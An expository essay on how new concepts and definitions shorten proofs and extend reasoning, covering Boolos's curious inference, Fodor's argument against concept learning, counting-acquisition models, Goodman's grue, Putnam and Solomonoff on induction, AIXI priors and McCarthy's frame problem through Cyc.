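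Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later showed how proofs can be shortened in this way. When we add Peano arithmetic's Gödel sentence G to it as a new axiom, the enlarged theory can prove "G or B" almost immediately for any statement B. If a computable function limited how much longer the shortest proof in Peano arithmetic could be, whenever one existed, we could find out whether Peano arithmetic proves "G or B" by checking every proof up to that limit. But Peano arithmetic proves "G or B" exactly when B follows from Peano arithmetic together with not-G. That theory is consistent and contains Robinson arithmetic, and no procedure can decide what follows from such a theory, so no such function exists.

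A stronger theory can shorten proofs even if it proves nothing new in the old vocabulary. The theory ACA₀ adds the concept of a set of numbers to Peano arithmetic, along with axioms under which, roughly, every arithmetical condition defines a set. It is a conservative extension, meaning that it proves no arithmetical statements that Peano arithmetic can't, but Ketland notes that its proofs of some of them are vastly shorter.

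### Boolos's curious inference

In 1987 George Boolos gave a small example in which the difference is astronomical. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, sets it out and checks it by machine. The vocabulary contains a name 1, function symbols s and f, and a property D. The five premises hold for all n and x:

1. f(n, 1) = s(1).
2. f(1, s(x)) = s(s(f(1, x))).
3. f(s(n), s(x)) = f(n, f(s(n), x)).
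4. D(1).
5. If D(x), then D(s(x)).

We can read s(x) as the next number after x, and write 5 for s(s(s(s(1)))). The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D.

On this reading, f(1, x) is twice x, f(2, x) is 2 to the power x, and f(3, x) is a tower of x twos. f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger. The conclusion follows in first-order logic, because we can calculate f(5, 5) from the first three premises and then apply premise 5 until we reach it. Without lemmas, the number of steps is comparable to f(5, 5). First-order lemmas help, but Boolos proved that any derivation in a standard textbook system still has at least f(4, 4) symbols, which is more than any physical device could write down.

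There is a short proof in second-order logic, which has a principle called comprehension. Under this principle, for every condition the language can express, there is a property that exactly the things meeting the condition have. A property is inductive if 1 has it and s(x) has it whenever x does. N is defined to contain exactly the things that have every inductive property.

Gottlob Frege had used the same method in 1879 to define "ancestor". Someone is Ivy's ancestor if they have every property that her parents have and that passes from each person to that person's parents. First-order logic can define an ancestor exactly n generations back for each n, but no single first-order formula built from "parent" covers ancestors of every generation.

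The proof of Boolos's conclusion goes as follows:

1. N is itself inductive. The number 1 has every inductive property, and if x has them all, so does s(x).
2. For every y in N, f(1, y) is in N. This is true when y is 1, because f(1, 1) is s(1). If it is true of y, it is true of s(y), because premise 2 only applies s twice more. So it is an inductive property of y, and everything in N has it.
3. Suppose that for some x, f(x, y) is in N whenever y is. The same is then true of s(x). First, f(s(x), 1) is s(1), which is in N. And if f(s(x), y) is in N, then so is f(s(x), s(y)), because premise 3 equates it with f(x, f(s(x), y)).
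4. Steps 2 and 3 show that "f(x, y) is in N whenever y is" is an inductive property of x. Everything in N therefore has it.
5. Since 5 is in N, so is f(5, 5). Premises 4 and 5 state that D is inductive, so f(5, 5) has D.

The proof does not require us to calculate f(5, 5). It is short because comprehension lets us treat the condition in step 4 as a property and apply the definition of N to it. The proof would still be short without the words "inductive" and "N", since it takes less than a page even with no abbreviations, according to Ketland's 2005 paper.

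Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, gave the problem to automated provers for higher-order logic, which extends second-order logic. None could solve it unaided. They then supplied two definitions, one for "inductive" and one for the relation between x and y when f(x, y) is in N, and three provers succeeded. The fastest, E, discovered the lemmas itself and took 13.8 seconds, or 0.3 seconds with a single combined definition.

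The provers had failed without help because their designers had concentrated on search methods that do not introduce new lemmas or properties. Leaving these out makes a search more manageable, but it also ruled out the short proof. In this experiment, people supplied the concepts that the machine reasoned with, although the definitions added nothing to what followed from the premises.

The same is true of more ordinary examples. Suppose 100 people each live in exactly one of 99 houses. Anyone who can count can see that at least two of them share a house. Ketland estimates that a first-order derivation of this that avoids numbers, sets and functions would probably need more than 100 million symbols.

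### Finite theories and the theoretician's dilemma

New vocabulary can even replace an infinite list of axioms with a finite one. The three axioms for "older" imply that nobody is their own mother, their own mother's mother, and so on for chains of every length. No finite set of these consequences implies the rest, because it would still allow a large enough circle of people, each the mother of the next.

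In 1952 Stephen Kleene proved that if a first-order theory has only infinite models and a procedure can list its axioms, we can add predicates, which are symbols for properties or relations, and find a finite set of axioms that proves exactly the same statements in the old vocabulary. In 1958 William Craig and Robert Vaught showed that we can also choose the new axioms so that every model of the old theory becomes a model of the new one once we interpret the extra predicates suitably. Peano arithmetic, for example, needs infinitely many axioms in its own vocabulary, but its extension ACA₀ proves the same arithmetical statements and needs only finitely many.

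In 1958, the philosopher Carl Hempel raised the possibility that scientists could do without their theoretical vocabulary. He called the problem "the theoretician's dilemma". Terms like "electron" are supposed to connect some observations with others. If they don't, nobody needs them, and if they do, a law that mentions only observations could make the same connection.

Craig had found a method that seemed to support this argument. If a machine can list a theory's axioms, it can also list the theorems that use only observational terms, as B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on. We want axioms that a machine can recognise, but there may be no test for whether a statement ever appears on this list. Craig therefore used as axioms B₁ once, B₂ twice, B₃ three times, and so on, joining the copies with "and". To check whether a statement is an axiom, a machine counts the copies, runs the list to that position and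 compares. The new theory has all the observational theorems of the old one and no theoretical terms.

In 1929, Frank Ramsey had suggested another method, replacing each theoretical term with a variable. The axioms for "older" become a single statement that there is a transitive relation that every mother has to her child and nobody has to themselves. This statement has the same first-order consequences about mothers as the original axioms. It removes the name "older" but keeps most of the content, because it still states that such a relation exists.

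The usual objection to Craig's method is that nobody could use the resulting theory. It has infinitely many axioms, and finding them requires first deriving theorems from the original theory, which contains the theoretical terms.

Hempel rejected the dilemma's conclusion, partly because theories also support inferences that are merely probable. Suppose a theory states only that white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine and catches fire at about 30 °C, and "white phosphorus" is its one theoretical term. These statements would all be true if there were no white phosphorus, so they have no observational consequences, and Craig's method leaves nothing. But a chemist who finds a substance that smells of garlic and dissolves in turpentine has some reason to keep it away from heat. This objection is stronger than the one about length, because removing the new term eliminates a useful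 inference altogether.

### What a system can express and what it can reach

An explicit definition does not change a language's expressive power, which is the range of things the language can state or define, however long the statement. It may still greatly increase the range of statements and proofs that a system can find and store with limited time and memory.

Ordinary mathematics depends on definitions to keep its expressions short. Bourbaki, a group of mathematicians who published under a collective name, estimated that their definition of the number 1 would take tens of thousands of symbols to write out in full. Mathias (2002), in *A term of length 4 523 659 424 929*, showed that it would take about 4.5 trillion.

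In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) measured the effect across MathLib, a library of roughly 500,000 definitions, lemmas and theorems for the proof assistant Lean. They counted how many basic terms each item would contain if every reference to another item were replaced with that item's full content until only basic terms remained. The count roughly doubled with each layer of references and reached about 10¹⁰⁴ for one theorem in algebraic geometry. The typical item as written stayed between about 50 and 120 tokens long, even hundreds of layers up. The expanded counts come from direct substitution, so they do not show that every alternative without the library's concepts would be as long.

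A concept that only shortens solutions can be indispensable to a reasoner with fixed limits. *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* (2021) calls inventing a predicate necessary if a learning program has no solution without it, and useful if it gives a smaller solution than any other. For defining ancestors ten generations back, "parent" is useful but not necessary if the program can consider any number of rules, but it becomes necessary if the program can consider at most 100, because the definition takes 1,024 rules without it.

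*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) points out that each new concept shortens some proofs but also gives a search more options at every step. A machine that added definitions indiscriminately could therefore make short proofs harder to find, even though more of them would exist.

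## Can a learner go beyond the language it starts with?

Adding the word "older" increased the expressive power of the family knowledge base, because no formula about mothers, fathers and grandmothers could define the word. But the designer added it, not the machine. From 1975 onwards, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody could add such a word by learning, and his argument applies to people as much as to machines.

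### Fodor's argument

Psychologists have often studied concept learning by showing people coloured shapes, calling some of them "daxes", and asking what a dax is. Suppose that a dax is anything small or red. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, use this kind of experiment to explain Fodor's reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it applies to and confirm one of them from experience.
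2. A learner can only form hypotheses that it can state in a language it already has.
3. The correct hypothesis is "a thing is a dax if and only if it is small or red". It contains an expression, "small or red", with the same content as the new concept.
4. The learner could therefore express the concept before learning it.
5. So learning cannot give anyone a language with more expressive power than the one they started with.

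On this view, the experiment only changes the learner's beliefs about which existing expression goes with the word "dax". Data can make some hypotheses more probable and others less so, but cannot add new ones. The argument also applies to neural networks, because a network's design fixes in advance which settings of its weights are possible.

In 1981 Fodor also argued that nearly all attempts to define everyday concepts in terms of simpler ones had failed. Mathematicians defined "prime number", but "fox" and "carburettor" don't seem to have definitions. If a concept has no parts, a learner can't assemble it, so Fodor concluded that most concepts are in some sense innate and that experience merely triggers them. He admitted he was not convinced himself. By 2008 he thought nobody could learn even "green or triangular", because anyone who can form the hypothesis can already think of things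 as green or triangular.

Turing discussed a similar puzzle in 1950. The rules of a learning machine must describe how it will react to anything that happens, so it seems they can never change. He answered that learning changes only less ambitious rules, which hold only for a time. A program can stay the same while the data it stores, including other programs, change completely.

### Which step to reject

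Many critics reject step 1, because people also learn by memorising, by habituation and by being told things. Others reject step 3. Daniel Weiskopf gives the example of someone who eats a sandwich and introduces a mental symbol for "the thing I had for lunch". Tomorrow's lunch may be pizza, but the symbol will still stand for sandwiches, so its content differs from that of the description that introduced it. This works because the person has encountered a sandwich, whereas a program that receives only axioms has encountered no comparable object to attach a new symbol to.

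Kim Sterelny's suggestion is closer to what a logical system could do. A student learns "mass" by learning how mass relates to force, acceleration and energy, without first defining it in terms the student already knows. The designer introduced the relation "older" in the same way, with three axioms. A program could generate a new relation symbol and try out axioms for it, which would extend its first-order vocabulary beyond what its existing symbols could define.

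A follower of Fodor has a good reply to this. Ramsey's method turns the axioms for "older" into the statement that some relation satisfies them. A program that tries out axioms for new symbols is in effect searching through such statements, so its designer has already given it a language more general than that of the knowledge base it extends.

Rule and Piantadosi accept step 5 but deny that it matters. Some languages are Turing-universal, meaning they can express every possible computation. Such a language can be as simple as a row of black and white squares with eight rules for updating them. If concepts are computations, a learner with a universal language cannot gain any expressive power. It can still lack a concept, unless we say that people possess every concept they could ever express. Carey objected to this use of "possess" because even the strongest opponent of innate ideas would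 then have to agree that we possess all our concepts at birth.

They also dispute Fodor's claim that most concepts have no parts. If the concept "carburettor" is a computation, it is made of simpler computations, as a letter in a computer's memory is made of bits, even if no combination of other concepts defines it. This is a strong reply to the 1981 argument for anyone who accepts that concepts are computations, though it does not explain how a learner finds the right combination of simpler computations.

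Naming new concepts also helps a learner with limited memory, as the 1,024 rules for distant ancestors illustrated. A mind that can combine at most five symbols at once cannot state a concept that needs six unless it first names two groups of three and then combines the names. Fodor accepted that lifting such limits could make new concepts available. He thought the limits theoretically uninteresting, but they matter a great deal when building a machine.

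### Bootstrapping and the twins

The psychologist Susan Carey argues that children do gain expressive power when they learn to count. Children can recite "one, two, three" and several more number words before they know what the words mean. A child at this stage may hand over one object when asked for one, and a handful when asked for any other number. Over about a year, the child learns what "two", "three" and sometimes "four" mean. Then, at about three and a half, the child suddenly understands all the other number words they can recite.

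Carey calls the mechanism Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The memorised list is a placeholder, a row of words in a fixed order with almost no meaning. The child connects the first few words with mental models of one, two and three objects, then notices that moving one word along the list corresponds to adding one object. By generalising this, the child gives every later word a meaning. Carey (2014) maintains that the process creates new primitives. If so, step 2 is false, because the child ends up with a hypothesis that could not be stated in the original language. Georges Rey replies that a child must be able to understand the analogy to draw it, so the child already had the expressive power.

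Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, make a more specific objection with a story about twins. Fran and Jan can both recite the number words up to "nine" and know what "one", "two" and "three" mean. Both then infer that the next word on the list always stands for one more object. Fran goes on to learn the ordinary number words, but a "diabolic parent" teaches Jan a list that returns to "none" after "nine". Jan therefore says there are "none" when there are ten cookies, and "one" when there are eleven or twenty-one.

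Jan follows the rule about the next word just as Fran does, but Jan's system has only ten numbers. The rule produces the natural numbers only if the list of words already has their structure, which never loops back or ends. Rips and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping assumes what it was supposed to explain.

### A program that learns to count

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, built a working model of this kind of learning. Its hypotheses are short programs that take a set of objects and return a number word. They chose 15 primitives from which to build these programs:

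| Kind | Primitives |
|---|---|
| Size tests | has exactly one member; exactly two; exactly three |
| Sets | remove one set from another; union; intersection; select a single member |
| Logic | and; or; not; if |
| Count list | next word; previous word; same word? |
| Recursion | apply the whole definition to another set |

None of the primitives in this list takes a number to the number after it, but a learner can build counting from them. The learner's definition returns "one" if the set has one member. Otherwise, it removes a member, applies itself to the rest, and returns the counting word that follows the result. Given three ducks, it removes one to leave two, then another to leave one. One duck gives "one", so two give "two" and three give "three".

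The data were pairs of words and sets. Piantadosi and colleagues took the frequencies of the number words from recorded English speech involving children aged 20 to 40 months, in which "one" is by far the most common. In the main run, each set had a 75% chance of being paired with the correct word and was otherwise paired with a random word. The program scored each definition by multiplying its prior probability, which was higher for short definitions, by how well it predicted the data. It searched by making a million random changes to definitions for each setting.

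With little data, the most probable definition covered only "one". With more data, it also covered "two", then "three", and after that the most probable was the counting definition, which covers the whole list. Children go through the same stages. The order arises because small numbers are common in speech, while each extra word makes a definition longer. Enough larger numbers in the data eventually justify the more complex counting definition.

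When the program leaps to counting depends on its designers' choices. In their main run, Piantadosi and colleagues cut the prior probability of any definition that uses recursion by a factor of about 70 billion. Without this penalty, the program leaps to counting soon after learning "one", while a much larger penalty keeps it at "four" for a long time. A wide range of penalties in between produces the order seen in children. Removing the size tests for two and three also makes the leap happen earlier.

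The program could also learn other systems. When the data labelled sets of six as "one" and sets of seven as "two", it learned to start again after five, with some help in the search. So the primitives did not force it to learn ordinary counting. But in Jan's case the list of words is a loop, and the program has "next word" as a primitive. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not directly explain how children learn that the next word is always new. They expect a preference for simple generalisations would be enough.

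Their reply to Fodor does not dispute steps 1 and 2, and the program's language never changes. They argue instead that a learner can produce something new by combining old primitives. This seems right if a concept is something that a system can reuse in further reasoning, because a definition can't be reused until it has been assembled. The program forms a concept of counting, but its designers supplied the language that made this possible.

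In *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, Das, Cheyette and colleagues object that earlier models, such as the 2012 one, build in the primitives that Fodor asks about. They also cite an experiment in which extra practice at counting small numbers led children to make the leap earlier. Carey's analogy can explain this result, but the 2012 model can't, because more examples of "one", "two" and "three" give a learner who already knows those words no reason to change. In their own model, the learner invents a new type of object, the number symbol, with its own operations for comparing and adding. So far, though, the program chooses among 75 candidate systems, including the correct one. The model explains how children come to consider the right kind of hypothesis better than it explains how a system could express something its designers had left out.

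Jacob Beck has dismissed deviant number sequences like Jan's as a problem that every account of learning from examples faces. That general problem is famous in the philosophy of science. Pantsar (2021), however, raises a stronger version of the challenge in *Bootstrapping of integer concepts*.

### Green, grue and bias

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman defined the word "grue" to apply to things first examined before some future date, say 1 January 2100, if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the second claim implies that emeralds first examined in 2100 or later will be blue.

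Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words the learner starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason to reject it. "Grue" applies to things first examined before 2100 if they are green, and to all others if they are blue. "Bleen" applies to things first examined before 2100 if they are blue, and to all others if they are green. A learner that starts with these two words has to define "green" as "grue if first examined before 2100, and otherwise bleen", which also mentions the date.

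The two vocabularies can define each other's words when both include "first examined before 2100", so they have the same expressive power. Yet a learner that prefers short hypotheses will expect emeralds to be green if it starts with one vocabulary and blue if it starts with the other. The choice of which words to define and which to treat as primitive can therefore change what the learner predicts, even though an explicit definition does not affect what follows from a set of axioms.

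Goodman's solution was to favour words that people have often used successfully in past predictions. A new machine has no such history, so its designer has to choose the words. *nativism rationalism and empiricism* (2014) connects this with Fodor, who called theories of learning "essentially inductive logics". An inductive logic needs a stock of suitable predicates before it can start, so it cannot explain where those predicates came from.

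In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the related argument that a program cannot generalise without bias. Gordon and desJardins report that he defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples.

A small case shows why. Objects can be large or small, red or blue, and round or square, which gives eight kinds. A concept can include or exclude each kind, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible concepts. Suppose that a teacher labels three kinds:

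- Large, red and round: a dax.
- Small, red and square: a dax.
- Large, blue and round: not a dax.

Five kinds remain, so 2⁵, or 32, concepts fit the examples. Each remaining kind is a dax under exactly 16 of them, so a learner that gives all 32 equal weight cannot predict whether an unseen kind is a dax. This will still be true when only one kind is left.

Now suppose the learner's language can only join features with "and". "Red" is the only concept it can state that fits the three examples, so it can classify every object. But if the teacher then says that a small, blue, round object is also a dax, no concept in the language fits all four examples. The teacher meant "small or red", which the learner cannot express or learn because of the same restriction that let it learn from the first three examples.

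Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) described this difficulty and proposed programs that extend their own language when it fails. Their framework uses several sources of knowledge to recommend plausible extensions. Such a program can go beyond its initial vocabulary, but it needs a bias about which extensions to try.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 Hilary Putnam argued that no method of induction that a computer could carry out will eventually learn every pattern. If he was right, we can't use such a universal method to avoid choosing a bias for each task. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to give induction a logic of its own, with exact degrees of confirmation.

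Imagine an endless series of objects, each of which has a property G or lacks it. We can write the series as 1s and 0s. A method receives the series so far and predicts the next digit. Putnam's construction, in a simplified form, defeats any computable method:

1. Run the method before any digits have appeared. Make the first digit the opposite of its prediction.
2. Run it on the digits so far, and again make the next digit the opposite of its prediction.
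3. Continue forever.

The method is computable, so a machine can follow these instructions. The resulting series is therefore a computable pattern, but the method gets every digit of it wrong.

For example, suppose the method predicts whichever digit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. It first predicts 0, so the series begins with 1. It then predicts 1, so the next digit is 0. Now there is a tie and it predicts 0, so the next digit is 1. The series is 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on, which a child could continue. A designer can add a rule for alternating series, but there will be a different series that the improved method always predicts wrongly, much as a theory with its Gödel sentence added has a new Gödel sentence.

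Putnam's argument also applies to people if our inductive reasoning is computable, because there is then a computable pattern that we would always miss. He pointed out that scientists can instead wait for somebody to propose a hypothesis and then test it against its rivals. This procedure can find any computable pattern that someone eventually proposes, but the proposals have to come from outside the procedure.

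### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed a method in 1964 that seems to do what Putnam had ruled out, and Leonid Levin put it on a firmer mathematical basis in 1970. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis. Choose a universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other, and feed it random bits as a program. The prior probability of a series x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x:

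M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p), over the shortest programs p whose output begins with x.

Here "shortest" means we leave out any program that only adds unnecessary bits to one already counted. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about 1/1,000,000, so simple patterns get a higher prior probability. To predict the next digit, the learner divides the probability of the series with that digit added by the probability of the series so far.

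The method learns every computable pattern. Suppose a program of k bits prints the true series. Then M gives every initial stretch of the series a probability of at least 2^(−k). The product of the probabilities that the learner gives to each correct digit in a stretch is at least as large as M's probability for it. Each time the learner gives the correct digit a probability of one half or less, the product at least halves, so this can happen at most k times, however long the series runs.

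Putnam's construction does not work against M because M cannot be computed. Finding the sum exactly requires knowing which programs will eventually print x, and some programs run forever without printing anything more. A machine can approach M from below by running more programs for longer, but in general it cannot tell how close it is. Since M's predictions cannot be computed, neither can the series that contradicts them.

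Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, examines whether this escape succeeds. An early version concludes that the proposal evades Putnam's argument in one respect, "only to fatally fall prey to it in another". CWI's *Sterkenburg argues universal method of prediction is impossible* reports the wider result that neither Solomonoff's definition nor any other can combine two conditions that a universal method must meet. Even if the escape succeeded, a designer could only build a computable approximation to M, and Putnam's argument applies to every approximation that makes definite predictions.

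### The choice of universal machine

M also depends on which universal computer we choose. The program for "green" may be shorter than the program for "grue" on one machine and longer on another. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translation program. If the first machine needs a translation program of c bits to imitate the second, its prior is never less than 2^(−c) times the second's. So a learner with the "wrong" machine makes at most about c extra mistakes. But c can be arbitrarily large, so a learner with finite data may never overcome a bad choice of machine.

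For an agent that acts, the damage can be permanent, because its actions affect which data it receives. In 2000 Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a prior like Solomonoff's over possible environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally in any computable environment. Jan Leike and Hutter disproved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by choosing universal machines that give AIXI a harmful prior. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes three examples:

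- **The dogmatic prior.** This gives most of the probability to environments where departing from a chosen policy leads to no reward ever again. AIXI then sticks to the policy as long as it expects the policy to bring more than a negligible reward. It never finds out that the threat was false, because it never tests it.
- **The indifference prior.** Each program begins with a string of bits that determines which of the agent's first m actions the machine will reverse. All strings are equally probable, so every course of action looks equally good. An agent that cares only about those m steps has no reason to prefer any action to another.
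- **The Gödel prior.** This stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, from taking any action.

All of these machines can express every computable hypothesis, so a richer language would not help. The agent can do better by exploring. With Thompson sampling, for instance, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. But the agent's designer has to choose both the machine and the exploration rule.

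### Hypotheses that nobody considered

Solomonoff's learner has every computable hypothesis on its list from the start. A practical reasoner has a short list and will sometimes meet a hypothesis that is not on it. For example, a doctor might think that a patient has disease A, with probability 0.6, or disease B, with probability 0.4. A colleague then mentions disease C, which the doctor has never heard of. Bayes' theorem revises a probability that a hypothesis already has, and C has none. If we say that C's probability was zero all along, no evidence can raise it.

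The usual precaution is to include a catch-all hypothesis, "something else". The doctor might give it a probability of 0.1 at the beginning and transfer part of that to C when the colleague mentions it. But suppose the patient develops a rash before then. To update on the rash, the doctor needs to know how probable a rash would be if the patient had "something else". That depends on which diseases the catch-all contains, and the doctor has not thought of them, so the catch-all makes no usable predictions.

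The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for revising beliefs when awareness grows. Some probability moves from the old hypotheses to the new one, and the old ones keep the same ratios to one another. If C receives 0.25, A falls from 0.6 to 0.45 and B from 0.4 to 0.3, so their ratio is still three to two. If the doctor later rules out C, ordinary Bayesian updating restores the original probabilities. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about how people choose between acts. The rule does not determine how much probability C should receive.

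Philosophers including Anna Mahtani, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have objected that a new possibility can rightly change the old ratios. Suppose that a detective strongly suspects the butler rather than the gardener, because the butler's fingerprints are on the knife. Someone then suggests an innocent explanation that the detective had never considered, which is that the butler may have carved the roast with it. The detective should now be less confident that it was the butler rather than the gardener. One could reply that the detective first notices a new possibility and then, in a second step, reconsiders the evidence. But then the rule covers only the first step, and most of the interesting reasoning happens in the second.

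A discovery can eliminate old possibilities as well as add new ones, and Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the model to allow for this. In both versions, the new possibility comes from outside, as C came from the doctor's colleague. The rule describes how to fit a new concept into existing beliefs, but not how a machine could come up with one.

### Goals stated in old concepts

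A learner may also replace its concepts altogether, and this can affect its goals. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers agents whose goals refer to states or objects in their model of the world (their "ontology"). If such an agent adopts a better model, its goal may no longer be well defined. He calls this an ontological crisis and argues that the agent must resolve it before it can plan towards its goals.

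Suppose a designer tells a machine to send every child's mother a birthday card, and gives it the family knowledge base. In every family it knows, the same woman provided the egg, gave birth and raised the child. The machine later learns about egg donation, surrogacy and adoption, and replaces "mother" with three separate relations. It could rewrite its goal if it had an explicit definition of "mother" in the new vocabulary. But several definitions pick out the same woman in every old family and can pick out different women in the new ones.

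De Blanc argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for such cases, and he tries some possible approaches on simple examples. Rules for revising beliefs are not enough, because the machine may have no false beliefs to correct. For example, it can know who provided the egg, who gave birth and who raised the child without knowing which of them should get the card.

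## Can enough hand-written knowledge make logical reasoning open-ended?

Designers might avoid the problem of how a machine forms concepts by supplying so many that it rarely needs a new one. Someone who has added "older" to the family knowledge base could also add "birthday", "school" and "egg donor", with axioms for each. In the 1950s, John McCarthy proposed a program that would work from everyday knowledge of this kind, and a team in Texas later spent four decades writing such axioms by hand.

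### A program that takes advice

McCarthy described his program, the Advice Taker, in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). At the time, changing what a program did usually meant rewriting it. McCarthy wanted people to be able to improve the Advice Taker just by telling it things, without knowing how it worked. In his main example, someone at a desk at home wants to go to the airport. From statements about where the desk, the car and the airport are, and rules about walking and driving, the program would deduce that the person should walk to the car and drive to the airport.

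McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, divided intelligence into an epistemological part, which represents the world so that solutions to problems follow from the stated facts, and a heuristic part, which finds the solutions. They worked only on the epistemological part. They described a "Missouri program" that checks a person's proof that some action will achieve a goal and then performs the action, without doing any searching itself.

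Their plan assumed that our common-sense view of the world is roughly correct, so a machine could use the concepts people already have. They also considered evolving programs by random mutation and selection, which would not require anyone to understand intelligence first. They thought this might work, but it seemed dangerous to them because people could lose control of an intelligent program if nobody knew how its intelligence worked.

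One reason to use logic for this rather than a simpler way of storing facts is that people often have incomplete knowledge. Moore (1982), in *The Role of Logic in Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning*, argued that only systems based on formal logic had dealt with the problems this raises. In a standard example, block A is on block B, which is on block C. A is green and C is blue, but we don't know the colour of B. Even so, there must be a green block directly on top of a block that isn't green. If B is green, it is on top of C, and if B is not green, A is on top of it. To store these facts in a table that lists a colour for every block, we would have to guess the colour of B, whereas with logic we can leave it open and still reach the answer.

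### Saying what does not change

Reasoning about actions turned out to be harder. McCarthy and Hayes used the word "situation" for the complete state of the world at a moment. In a simplified version of their notation, result(a, s) is the situation that follows when someone performs action a in situation s. An effect axiom describes what an action changes:

For all x, c and s: x has colour c in result(paint(x, c), s).

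Suppose that block A is green and the machine moves it onto block B. What colour is A now? The effect axioms for moving and painting do not settle this, because they have a model in which A stays green and another in which moving a block turns it blue. The machine needs a further axiom:

For all x, y, z, c and s: if x has colour c in s, then x has colour c in result(move(y, z), s).

This is a frame axiom, and the need for so many of them is the frame problem. Suppose there are four actions (moving, painting, heating and labelling a block) and six properties (position, colour, temperature, label, weight and shape), and each action changes one property of one block. There are 24 pairs of an action and a property. In 20 of them, the action never changes the property, and we need a frame axiom for each. In the other four, the action changes the property of one block, but we still need a frame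 axiom for all the other blocks, since painting A does not change the colour of B. The four effect axioms therefore require 24 frame axioms. In general, m actions and n properties require m × n frame axioms, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties require 100,000.

We can replace the whole list with a default rule that whatever is true before an action is still true afterwards, unless the axioms imply otherwise. This goes beyond ordinary logic, where adding an axiom never removes a conclusion, because the old derivation still works. With the default rule, we can conclude that A is still green after the move, but we must withdraw that conclusion if somebody adds an axiom that A's paint turns blue whenever the block moves. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic. In *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), McCarthy accepted that common sense seems to require extensions of mathematical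 logic.

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a problem with default rules that became known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at Fred. If we apply the default rule to the gun first, it is still loaded after the wait, so Fred dies. But if we apply the rule to Fred first, he is still alive after the shot, and the gun must have become unloaded during the wait. The default rule permits both stories, although nobody would believe the second. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), McCarthy reported that his group had already produced two solutions, which give priority to earlier events.

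Raymond Reiter later showed how to shorten the list without leaving ordinary logic. His method uses one successor-state axiom for each property, which covers every way that the property can change:

For all x, c, a and s: x has colour c in result(a, s) if and only if a is paint(x, c), or x has colour c in s and a does not paint x a different colour.

A stays green because moving a block doesn't paint it. Six axioms of this kind, together with statements that the four actions are different, replace the 28 effect and frame axioms. A thousand properties would need a thousand axioms, one for each property. The method also handles the example of Fred, because a loaded gun stays loaded unless an action unloads it, and waiting doesn't unload it.

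### Exceptions and relevance

A successor-state axiom is true only if the designer has listed everything that can change the property it describes. The designer can make sure of this in a world of toy blocks, but a real room may contain causes the designer left out, such as sunlight that fades the paint.

McCarthy and Hayes met the same difficulty with a rule about telephones. Under this rule, if someone looks up a friend's number and dials it while the friend is at home, the two will talk. But the page may be missing from the phone book, the caller may be blind, the company may have printed the wrong number, or the friend may suddenly have fallen ill. A designer can add a condition to exclude each of these cases, but can always think of more. Researchers call this the qualification problem.

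McCarthy and Hayes suggested writing that dialling *normally* leads to a conversation. The machine could then conclude that a conversation will probably follow, unless it has a statement to the contrary, such as that the phone system is broken. They warned that the idea was very tentative, but later default logics made it precise. This approach saves the designer from writing every exception into the rule. The machine must still recognise exceptions, which it can do only if its vocabulary can describe them and its axioms connect them with telephone calls. If a landslide has cut the line and the vocabulary cannot describe landslides, nobody can tell the machine what happened.

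These methods also don't determine which facts a machine should think about. In 1984 the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to pull a wagon out of a room containing a bomb. The robot works through the consequences of its plan, and has just proved that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls, when the bomb explodes. Its designers then build a robot that can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room identifying thousands of irrelevant consequences to ignore. A successor-state axiom lets a robot prove quickly that the walls keep their colour, but doesn't stop it from considering the question.

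### Cyc

In 1984, Douglas Lenat started Cyc, the largest attempt to write down common sense. It was meant to supply the knowledge that encyclopedia writers assume their readers already have. Examples in Lenat (1995) include "You have to be awake to eat" and the fact that halving a lump of peanut butter leaves two lumps of peanut butter, while halving a table does not leave two tables. Lenat expected that once Cyc had enough of this knowledge, it would begin to learn the rest by reading and carry out its own scientific experiments.

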